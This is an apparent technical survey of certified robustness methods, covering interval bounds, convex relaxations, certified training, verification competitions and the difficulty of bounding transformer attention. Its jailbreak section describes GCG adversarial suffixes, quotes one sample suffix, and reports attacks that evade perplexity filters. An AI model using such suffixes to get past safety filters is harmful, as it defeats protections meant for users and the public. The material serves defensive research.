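# Scalability limits of certified robustness methods for large language models

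## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's output keeps a stated property for every input in a stated set of altered inputs, called the perturbation set. Such proofs are useful because machine-learning models that do well on ordinary inputs can fail on deliberately altered ones. In 2013, researchers showed that a change to an image too small for a person to notice could make a leading image classifier mislabel it with high confidence. Language models have a related weakness, in that adding a few nonsense words after a dangerous request can be enough to make a chatbot answer it.

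Researchers began proving such statements for image classifiers in the late 2010s and later tried to carry the methods over to language models. Some methods reason through the network layer by layer, and their proofs become too slow or too weak as networks grow. Others only query the model, sending it many altered copies of an input and drawing a conclusion from the answers. Querying works on a model of any size, but for text it has mostly yielded proofs about small edits, and it takes a lot of computation. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, put the number of queries for one common method, randomized smoothing, at 10,000 to 100,000 per input.

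### Prompts, jailbreaks and filters

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. The prompt is the sequence the user supplies. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks are written in plain English. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) mentions one that tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes.

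Other jailbreaks come from a search program. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), builds an adversarial suffix, a string appended to a harmful request so that the model or its filter no longer treats the request as harmful. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the model starts explaining how to make an explosive after the suffix "hilt thou ordinary the our tly" is added to the request. Suffixes of 20 tokens worked up to 84% of the time, even on models such as GPT-3.5 whose weights the attackers could not see.

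One remedy is a safety filter, a classifier (often itself a language model) that labels a prompt harmful or safe before it reaches the main model. Because a filter has only two possible outputs, it is much easier to prove something about it than about a chatbot's free-form answers. Delattre and Cao write that researchers have settled for controlling the filter's decision because they cannot yet control the main model's output.

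### Why researchers wanted proofs

A defence that withstands known attacks may fail against new ones. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took nine defences for image classifiers from the ICLR 2018 conference, all without proofs of robustness, and attacked them with full access to the model. They broke six completely and one partly, while keeping their changes to the images within the limits set by each defence's designers. They also point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists. No amount of testing with known attacks can show this.

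The same thing has happened with language models. GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to reject any prompt with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that such a filter caught essentially every GCG suffix, though it also flagged somewhat under one in ten ordinary prompts. When they changed the attack to aim for low perplexity as well, it mostly stopped working. But Kumar and colleagues soon pointed to newer attacks that evade perplexity filters by generating natural-looking text, and Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, built a stronger search that succeeded on all 50 of their test prompts against each of three models behind a perplexity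 filter. Their attacker knew everything about the defence, which real attackers usually do not, but the earlier tests could not have predicted this result.

### The four parts of a certificate

The value of a certificate depends on what property it proves, over which perturbation set, with what confidence, and for exactly which system. For example, the main result of Kumar and colleagues is that their procedure, erase-and-check, certifiably detects 92% of harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

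The property here is that a harmful prompt keeps the label "harmful". It does not cover the chatbot's answers or the labelling of safe prompts. A filter that labelled everything harmful would receive a perfect certificate but be useless, so Kumar and colleagues separately measured how often their procedure lets ordinary safe prompts through. The rate was 97%, which is a test result and not a proven guarantee. For image classifiers, the usual property is that the label does not change, whether or not it is correct. Papers on images therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for a given size of change.

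The perturbation set in the specimen contains the harmful prompt followed by any string of at most 20 tokens. It doesn't include paraphrases of the request or versions wrapped in a role-playing story. For images, the set is normally a ball, which contains every image within some distance of the original. The certified radius is the largest distance for which the proof holds on a given input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that a radius of 1.0 in ℓ2 (straight-line) distance allows changing one pixel by 255, the whole range from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. For text, a common choice is ℓ0 distance, the number of positions at which two inputs of equal length differ.

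Certificates can be deterministic, meaning they hold with certainty, or probabilistic, meaning they rely on random sampling and hold with a stated confidence. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) defines a probabilistic verifier by a small number α. If some change in the set would break an input, the verifier must withhold its certificate with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.001, it would wrongly certify a breakable input at most once in a thousand runs on average. This error probability comes from the verifier's random sampling, so it does not grow with the number of attacks tried, and 99.9% confidence does not mean that 99.9% of attacks are stopped.

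Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model whose answers vary from run to run, as one of their filters, and estimated its accuracy from 60,000 random draws of harmful prompts. The 99.9% confidence applies to the average over that collection of prompts, for which the 92% figure is correct to within one percentage point. For a single prompt, the guarantee is that erase-and-check flags any version with a suffix at least as often as the filter flags the original. Their other filter, a small classifier called DistilBERT, gives the same answer every time, so it needs no allowance for variation between runs.

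A certificate also applies only to a specific system. The proof holds for erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from the prompt and runs the filter on what remains. It does not hold for the filter alone or for the chatbot behind it. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues prove their randomized smoothing theorem for a "smoothed" classifier, which takes a majority vote over a base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the image. The base classifier may still be fragile, and anyone who deploys it without the voting has no certificate.

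### The simplest case: a linear classifier

Li and colleagues write the task of certifying a classifier as a minimisation. The quantity minimised is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, over the whole perturbation set. If the minimum is above zero for every rival, no change in the set can alter the label. For a safety filter, the corresponding question is whether the lowest score for "harmful" stays above τ, the threshold for flagging an input.

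For a linear classifier, one can solve the minimisation by hand. The classifier computes a score wᵀx + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The size of the score is the margin. If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2), the score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, so the classifier puts x in the positive class with a margin of 12.

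Now add a change δ to the input. The score becomes 12 + wᵀδ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, wᵀδ cannot fall below −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, the negative product of the two lengths. The length, or norm, of w is √(9 + 16) = 5. So the new score is at least 12 − 5‖δ‖₂, and it stays positive as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below 12/5 = 2.4. This is the certified ℓ2 radius, and the general formula is

|wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖₂,

the margin divided by the norm of the weights.

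No certificate can certify a larger radius in this example. *DeepFool* (2015) shows that the smallest change that reaches a linear classifier's boundary is perpendicular to it. Here that change is (−1.44, −1.92), which has length 2.4 and moves the input to (1.56, 0.08), where the score is exactly zero.

The margin is divided by the norm because multiplying w and b by ten raises the margin to 120 without moving the boundary, so the radius is still 2.4. A high score alone therefore does not guarantee a large radius. The radius also depends on the choice of distance. If an attacker may set one coordinate to any value, moving the first coordinate from 3 to −2 lowers the score to −3 and flips the label. At this point, the classifier has a certified radius of 2.4 in ℓ2 distance and 0 in ℓ0 distance.

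In a neural network, the score's slope varies with the input, so there is no single w to divide by. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, divided instead by an upper limit on the slope within a ball around the input. They described this as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs, and worked it out for kernel methods (an older family of classifiers) and for networks with one hidden layer. They warned that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

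### Bounds from above and below

An attack gives an upper bound on the true radius, and a certificate gives a lower bound. In the example, the true radius is 2.4. An attacker who lowers only the first coordinate must lower it by 4 to reach the boundary, which shows that the radius is at most 4. A verifier who wants to avoid the square root might replace the norm with the sum 3 + 4 = 7, which is always at least as large, and certify a radius of 12/7, or about 1.71.

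Across a test set, empirical robustness is the share of inputs that known attacks failed to break. Some of those inputs may have a weakness that the attacks missed, so this share is an upper bound on true robustness, while certified accuracy is a lower bound (setting aside sampling error). The gap between them can be wide. When Chen and colleagues used 20-token suffixes to attack defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the prompt, between 62% and 88% of harmful prompts were still refused. They do not believe these figures reflect true robustness, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. They suspect that the randomness hindered the search and that it missed many successful suffixes.

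A proof method is sound if it never certifies an input when some change in the set would flip the label. It is complete if it declines to certify only when such a change exists. The shortcut with 7 in place of 5 is sound, but it is incomplete because it declines to certify the input against changes of size 2, although none of them flips the label. When an incomplete method declines, the input may be fragile, or the method's arithmetic may be too crude to certify it. Probabilistic methods are not strictly sound, because they have a small probability of certifying wrongly, typically 0.01% according to *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024).

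Completeness is desirable but takes too much computation. Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, so in practice the known methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues could find no exact method that had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual neurons). Approximation is also hard in general. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would certify.

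### Why text differs from images

Each pixel value in an image can change slightly, but text changes only by whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about 171 billion variants that differ from it in exactly two positions, and there are more than 10⁸⁹ possible 20-token suffixes. Checking every suffix is infeasible, and even checking every two-token substitution would take a lot of computation.

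A certificate can also cover embeddings, the vectors into which language models turn text. It then guarantees that the model's output stays the same for every point in a ball around a sentence's embedding. Casadio and colleagues point out that usually only a tiny fraction of those points correspond to sentences, so the proof may cover infinitely many vectors but hardly any text. Smaller balls are easier to verify but contain even fewer sentences. The ball may also include sentences that should be classified differently. Their example is a classifier that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A question about enjoying conversation may have an embedding close to that of such a question, and a certificate for the ball would then guarantee that the classifier mislabels it.

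Small changes to images mattered because people would not notice them. This reason does not apply to chatbots because, as Jain and colleagues observe, nobody checks the prompts by eye. Attackers gain little from hiding their edits, and the only limit on length is the amount of text the model can take in. Kumar and colleagues add that an adversarial suffix may be longer than the request it follows. A small perturbation set for text is therefore chosen mainly for the sake of the proof, and attackers need not stay inside it.

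Replacing a single word can drastically change a sentence's meaning, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), a survey, lists among the main obstacles to applying image methods to text. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a neighbour?" differ in one word, and a filter ought to treat them differently. If the filter is certified never to change its label within one substitution, it must be wrong about one of them. For images, a larger certified radius is nearly always better, at least until the picture starts to show something else, but a single edit to text can already change what it means. Certifying only that harmful prompts stay labelled harmful avoids part of the problem, but a suffix can also make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues give the example of a suffix that asks the model to refuse and explain the danger.

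Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a deeper difference between images and language in *Position*. For images, the property depends on the original input. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack, so it makes sense to consider only inputs close to the original. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so the perturbation set has no natural boundary. They add that "harmful" has no formal definition, and conclude that there is little hope of building defences for language models on principled foundations. This conclusion seems too strong for filters, since certificates for them exist. But those certificates use a filter's verdict in place of the missing definition, so they guarantee nothing about a harmful request that the filter does not recognise in the first place.

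## Interval bounds and convex relaxations

For a linear classifier, finding the certified radius takes one division. A neural network stacks many linear layers with a simple nonlinear function between them, most commonly the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The ReLUs keep the layers from collapsing into a single linear map, where the division would still work, so a verifier has to work out what each neuron can output as the input ranges over the perturbation set. This is called bound propagation, and the version that needs the least computation keeps two numbers per neuron, a lower and an upper bound on its output.

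### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) moves a box through the network one layer at a time. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, and each input coordinate lies within some distance of a centre. Write c for the list of centres and r for the list of distances. The layer's outputs then lie within r′ of c′, where

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

and |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives essentially this rule, in terms of the box's centre and edge length. The ReLU step is even simpler. Since ReLU never decreases, an interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The verifier repeats both steps up to the last layer and certifies the input if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every rival. All this costs about as much as running the network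 twice.

Suppose each coordinate of x = (3, 2) can change by up to 1 in the earlier linear classifier, where w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The centre is 12 and r′ is 3 + 4 = 7, so the score lies between 5 and 19 and the label cannot flip. The allowed inputs form a ball in ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. Intervals are exact here, since the input (2, 1) attains the lower bound of 5.

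Interval bounds stop being exact when two neurons depend on the same input. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1] outputs the absolute value of x, so its true output range is [0, 1]. In interval arithmetic, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU output lies in [0, 1] and the sum lies in [0, 2]. But an output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The intervals don't capture the fact that one neuron is zero whenever the other is positive. A verifier using them therefore could not prove that the output stays below 1.5, although it does.

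These losses compound with depth. For example, a layer that turns (x, y) into ((x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2) preserves lengths, and applying it twice gives back the original point. If x and y both start in [−1, 1], their true range after two layers is still [−1, 1], but the intervals have grown to [−2, 2]. After 20 layers the intervals are [−1024, 1024], even though the true range is unchanged and the network contains no ReLUs. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) also note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the error of interval bounds grows with network depth.

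### Keeping track of the input

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are two closely related methods that avoid much of this loss. They bound each neuron by linear functions, where IBP uses fixed numbers. When a ReLU's input z is never negative, the ReLU is just z, and when z is never positive, it is 0. The difficult case is an interval [l, u] that contains both signs. The ReLU then has a kink, and the tightest straight line above it is the chord joining its two endpoints:

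ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU function. Replacing the ReLU with the region between such a line and an upper bounding line is a convex relaxation.

In the absolute-value example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons. The upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 for the first ReLU and (1 − x)/2 for the second, and their sum is 1 because the x terms cancel. With slope 0 for both lower lines, the lower bound is 0, so the linear method gives [0, 1], the true range. The terms can cancel because the linear method keeps both bounds in terms of x, whereas interval arithmetic replaces x with its extreme values before adding the bounds.

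In a deep network, the verifier starts from the quantity to be bounded, such as the correct class's lead over another class, and works backwards. For a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight by its upper line. It continues until the bound is a single linear function of the input, which it can minimise over the ball as it would for a linear classifier. The drawback is the amount of computation, because drawing the chords requires l and u for every neuron, and the verifier has to repeat the backward pass for the intermediate layers to get them.

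For the lower slope, CROWN chooses 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise, which keeps the relaxed region small but does not always give the best final bound. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2 on [−1, 1], so it never goes below 0. Slopes of 0 and 1 give the lower bounds −x/2 and x/2, which both fall to −1/2 on this interval, while a slope of 1/2 gives exactly 0. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

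### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes can tighten linear bounds only to a limited extent. For example, a network can compute the larger of two numbers as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y each range over [0, 1], the true maximum is 1, but interval bounds give an upper bound of 2. The linear method gives 1.5. Since x − y lies in [−1, 1], the method bounds ReLU(x − y) above by (x − y + 1)/2, so the whole expression is at most (x + y + 1)/2, which equals 1.5 at x = y = 1.

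A different line cannot improve the bound of 1.5, because the chord is already the tightest upper bound for a ReLU considered by itself. At x = y = 1, the ReLU's input and true output are both 0, but the relaxation allows an output of 1/2. Any method that relaxes one neuron at a time has this problem.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that many of the fast verifiers of the time belonged to one family. For ReLU networks, the best possible result within this family was the solution of a linear program, which the fast verifiers only approximated. The paper tested how much this approximation contributed to their weak certificates, since solving the linear program exactly might give much better ones.

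To find out, they solved the linear programs exactly for a range of networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), some with ordinary training and others with training for robustness. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap between what the fast verifiers could certify and what attacks could break. This is strong evidence that the weakness came from relaxing neurons one at a time, at least for the networks of 2019. The barrier does not apply to methods that consider several neurons together or split the problem into cases.

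### Exact verification

Splitting into two cases proves that the maximum of x and y is at most 1, which the relaxation could not prove. If x ≥ y, the ReLU equals x − y and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x < y, the ReLU is 0 and the output is y, which is also at most 1.

A branch-and-bound verifier first tries a fast relaxation. If this fails, it picks a ReLU whose input can have either sign, splits the problem into a positive case and a negative case, and bounds each one. It keeps splitting the cases that remain undecided. The current leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on a GPU. Its β-CROWN component includes each case's sign condition in the bounds, and other components tighten the bounds by adding constraints called cutting planes.

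Given enough time, a method that splits on the sign of each undecided ReLU input can settle any verification question about a ReLU network. But 50 undecided ReLUs produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion. Good bounds rule out most of these cases early if the problem is easy, but few if it is hard.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the difficulty is not just a defect of this algorithm. They showed that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

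In outline, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" is 1 − c. If the three terms of a clause add up to s, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. These values add up to the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true. Because inputs could also take values such as one half, the network also computes ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − a) for each input a, which reaches 1/2 only when a is 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network can reach these totals would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which is possible only if P = NP.

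NP-completeness describes the worst case, and networks are not normally trained to encode logic problems. A trained network may be far easier to verify than the worst case, and how much easier depends heavily on how it was trained.

### Training networks to be certifiable

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Ideally, robust training would reduce the worst loss over the perturbation set, but computing that is as hard as verification. Adversarial training instead attacks each training image and reduces the loss on the attacked version. This loss is a lower bound on the worst case, since the attack may have missed a worse perturbation. Certified training reduces an upper bound, which it computes by running intervals through the network, finding the smallest lead the intervals allow the correct class over each rival, and calculating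 the loss from those leads.

Melis and colleagues adversarially trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, meaning that each pixel value could shift by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. The network classified 73.55% of unaltered images correctly, and 41.99% remained correct under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. When they tried to certify the network with the verifier α,β-CROWN, it did not prove robustness for any of the first ten images, with up to 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

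This network then served as a teacher for a second one with the same architecture, which learned to match the teacher's outputs on attacked images while also reducing an interval-based loss. Attacks failed on 36.69% of images, and α,β-CROWN certified 35.84%. The second network's true robustness lies between these figures, so a better verifier could raise the certified share by less than one percentage point. This training lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 20 points, to 53.69%.

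Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter linear relaxations has consistently worked worse than training with plain intervals, even though tighter bounds are closer to the worst case. They cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that the tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise.

CROWN's rule for choosing slopes shows how this can happen. If a neuron's input lies in [−1, 0.99], the rule picks slope 0 and the lower bound on the neuron's output is 0. If a tiny change in the weights moves the interval to [−1, 1.01], the rule picks slope 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. Gradient descent works poorly with such jumps because it relies on small changes in the weights having small effects. The interval lower bound is 0 in both cases.

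A second explanation, which Melis and colleagues take from Mao and colleagues, is that interval training changes the network so that its interval bounds become tight. In the absolute-value network, the interval bound is twice the true maximum because two neurons depend on x in opposite ways, and a loss based on that bound penalises such arrangements. Training can therefore remove much of the structure that makes intervals loose on an ordinary network. Some of that structure was presumably useful, which would account for part of the lost accuracy.

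Recent methods therefore use intervals sparingly. One popular loss is a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. Another method, SABR, propagates a small box around an attacked image instead of the full perturbation set. The resulting loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, but the certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the trained network. Melis and colleagues varied the weight on the interval loss between 0.0005 and 0.05 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Lowering the weight raised ordinary accuracy and, at first, certified accuracy. Below a certain weight, the network quickly became impossible to certify.

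### What intervals can express

If training has to produce networks that suit interval bounds, it matters what such networks can compute. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) gave the first theoretical answer in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proving that ReLU networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network has a practical size or that training would find it.

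A year later the same three researchers proved a more pessimistic result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021). For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The two theorems are compatible because the network is chosen after the function and desired precision in the earlier one, but before the robustness requirement in the later one.

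They proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points, each at least 2 apart, for which interval bounds cannot prove that any such network classifies every point correctly within that radius. A perfectly robust classifier does exist, because balls of radius α around these points do not touch. The number of points needed grows only in proportion to 1/α.

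*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows that tighter relaxations allow exact analysis of a larger class of functions of a single input. With several inputs, even the tightest relaxation of individual neurons cannot give exact bounds on every input box for a class of simple functions that are convex, monotone and piecewise linear, such as the maximum of two numbers, however the ReLUs are wired. Rewiring can still make the bounds exact on one particular box. For example, when x and y lie in [0, 1], the network 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)) computes their maximum, and even interval bounds limit it to 1, because the outer ReLU is never negative.

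These theorems concern exact or universal proofs, but a certificate can be useful without either. They do not imply that certified accuracy must stay at any particular level, though they make the slow progress less surprising.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives recent deterministic results. AD-CERT is the teacher-based method of Melis and colleagues. SortNet and LipNeXt instead use network designs that prevent the outputs from changing faster than the inputs.

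| Dataset | Perturbation set | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

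On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, at 40.39%. Ordinary image classifiers have long exceeded 95% on this dataset, so the certified networks are around 40 points less accurate even on unaltered images. Progress has also been slow. Plain interval training, which dates from the late 2010s, still certifies 35.28% in the same comparison when run with modern settings. Newer methods for ReLU networks have added about half a point to this, though they have raised accuracy on unaltered images from 48.51% to 53.69%.

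The gains over plain interval training are larger when the perturbation set is smaller. AD-CERT certifies 9 points more at 2/255 and 8 points more on TinyImageNet at 1/255. SortNet loses its advantage on TinyImageNet, where it certifies only 18.18%.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled deterministic certificates to networks with one to two billion parameters, which seems to contradict the claim that such methods fail as networks grow. These certificates depend on the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the network can magnify a change in its input. A verifier can bound this constant by multiplying the constants of the layers. If each of 100 layers can magnify a change by a factor of 1.2, the product is about 80 million and the certified radius is practically zero, but if every layer has a constant of 1, the product stays at 1 at any depth. Delattre and Cao give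 the certified ℓ2 radius as the correct class's lead in score divided by √2 times the network's constant, which takes one run of the network to compute.

LipNeXt gets this property from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them, and from operations that shift parts of the image by one position. Hu and colleagues found a way to keep the matrices orthogonal throughout training that takes little computation, even for large models. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening the network from about 64 million to a billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only 0.6 points.

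However, the perturbation sets are small. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by one brightness step gives an ℓ2 distance of about 388/255, more than ten times the radius of 36/255. Delattre and Cao note that randomized smoothing certifies much larger ℓ2 radii on images.

Size alone also explains only part of LipNeXt's result. At the smaller radius, an earlier model with 86 million parameters and additional synthetic training images certified 40.7%, only half a point less than LipNeXt, which has two billion parameters and used no such images. LipNeXt shows that a large network can be certifiable if it is designed for certification from the start, but it does not analyse an existing large network. It leaves out every component whose Lipschitz constant could not be controlled, including attention, the central operation in today's language models.

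### What verifiers attempt on ordinary networks

Since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested verifiers on a shared set of problems. In 2026 the organisers gave 13 tools 3,618 questions about 553 networks, with an average time limit of about two and a half minutes. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. A verifier that two researchers had produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, came second.

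Because a false proof is a serious error, the scoring gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Deciding what counted as correct was difficult. Many verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round at every step, so an input very close to the boundary can get a different label depending on the software. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software version for checking counterexamples and stopped accepting inputs slightly outside the permitted set. They acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the implementation. A certificate for a network in exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the program that someone runs.

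The networks range from 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, and its inclusion does not mean that tools can verify it against arbitrary changes to an image. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the questions about VGG-16 range from changes to a single pixel up to changes to the entire image. When only one pixel changes, the verifier has very little uncertainty to track. Similarly, some of the other large networks, with up to 67 or 68 million parameters, have only two to five inputs that can vary. The numbers of varying inputs and undecided ReLUs affect the difficulty of verification at least as much as the number of parameters.

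The competition's only benchmark for classifying sentences uses a network with about 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers. Its vision transformers, which share the attention mechanism of language models, have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Kaulen and colleagues report that the designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. The questions concern changes of 1/255 to CIFAR-10 images, on which the models have an ordinary accuracy of about 60%. The designers removed questions that a basic linear method could settle, so these sizes are not the limit of what can be verified. But the smallest version of Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, is about 90,000 times larger than the largest of these transformers. Attention also uses operations such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions and requires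 separate bounds. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives such bounds.

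## Why transformers are hard to bound

Today's language models are transformers, which consist largely of linear layers and simple nonlinear functions that verifiers already handle. They also contain attention, which lets each token's vector take in information from the other tokens. Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas a ReLU network multiplies them only by fixed weights. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, derived linear bounds for the products in attention and built what they describe as the first verifier for transformers.

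### Queries and keys

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To compute how much one token draws on another, it takes the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key. When an attacker can alter the input, both the query and the key are uncertain.

Suppose one of these products is qk, with q in [2, 4] and k in [1, 3]. The interval [2, 12] is exact if q and k vary independently, but often they don't, because both depend on the same altered token. If q = 3 + x and k = 2 − x for some x in [−1, 1], the product is 6 − x − x², which lies between 4 and 6.25. The interval is then more than four times as wide as the true range.

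Shi and colleagues bound the product by two planes instead. With l and u for the lower and upper limits of each factor, the planes are

l_k q + l_q k − l_q l_k ≤ qk ≤ u_k q + l_q k − l_q u_k.

In the example, this gives q + 2k − 2 ≤ qk ≤ 3q + 2k − 6. Substituting for q and k turns the two bounds into 5 − x and 7 + x, so the product lies between 4 and 8. The lower limit is now exact, and the upper limit is much closer to the true maximum than 12 was.

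The upper plane exceeds the true product by (q − l_q)(u_k − k), which can be as large as the product of the two interval widths. Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the worst-case error, whereas doubling the input interval of a ReLU only doubles it. Loose bounds from early layers thus increase the error more in attention than in an ordinary layer. The errors also add up, since a single dot product can contain dozens of these products.

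### Softmax, values and normalisation

The layer next applies softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose there are two tokens, each with a score in [−1, 1]. Each exponential lies between 0.37 and 2.72, and their sum lies between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing the first interval by the second gives an upper bound of 3.7 on each weight, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the first weight as 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores, gives its true range, 0.12 to 0.88.

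Linear bounds on the exponential in softmax can be very loose. The curve bends upwards, so a chord bounds it from above and a tangent from below. Softmax then divides by the sum of exponentials, so Shi and colleagues have to keep the tangent above zero over the whole interval, which means it must touch the curve at a point less than 1 above the interval's lower end. If a score can range from 0 to 10, the tangent reaches at most about 27 at the upper end, where the exponential is about 22,000.

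The layer then multiplies each weight by its token's value, which is another product of uncertain numbers, and adds up the results. A verifier that bounds each weight separately also ignores that the weights add up to 1. If both tokens have a value of exactly 10, the output is 10 whatever the weights are, but bounding each weight separately between 0.12 and 0.88 allows any output from 2.4 to 17.6.

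Layer normalisation is even harder to bound. It keeps the numbers in each token's vector on a similar scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. To bound the standard deviation from below, the verifier needs lower bounds on the squared deviations, but the linear lower bound on a square is zero when the deviation could be positive or negative. If this happens for many of the numbers, the verifier has to allow for division by something close to zero.

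Shi and colleagues therefore removed the division step from normalisation in their models. For a two-layer model trained on Yelp reviews, this lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 91.5% and raised the average certified ℓ2 radius from 0.002 to 0.149. Distances between words also differed greatly between the two models, so it is fairer to compare each radius with the distance to the nearest word that flips the label. The certified radius covered about 0.02% of that distance with standard normalisation and 14% without the division. Later verification experiments have often used similarly simplified models, but most language models in use still include the division.

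### Attention has no Lipschitz constant

LipNeXt had to leave out attention because its certificates require a limit on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, and standard attention has no such limit.

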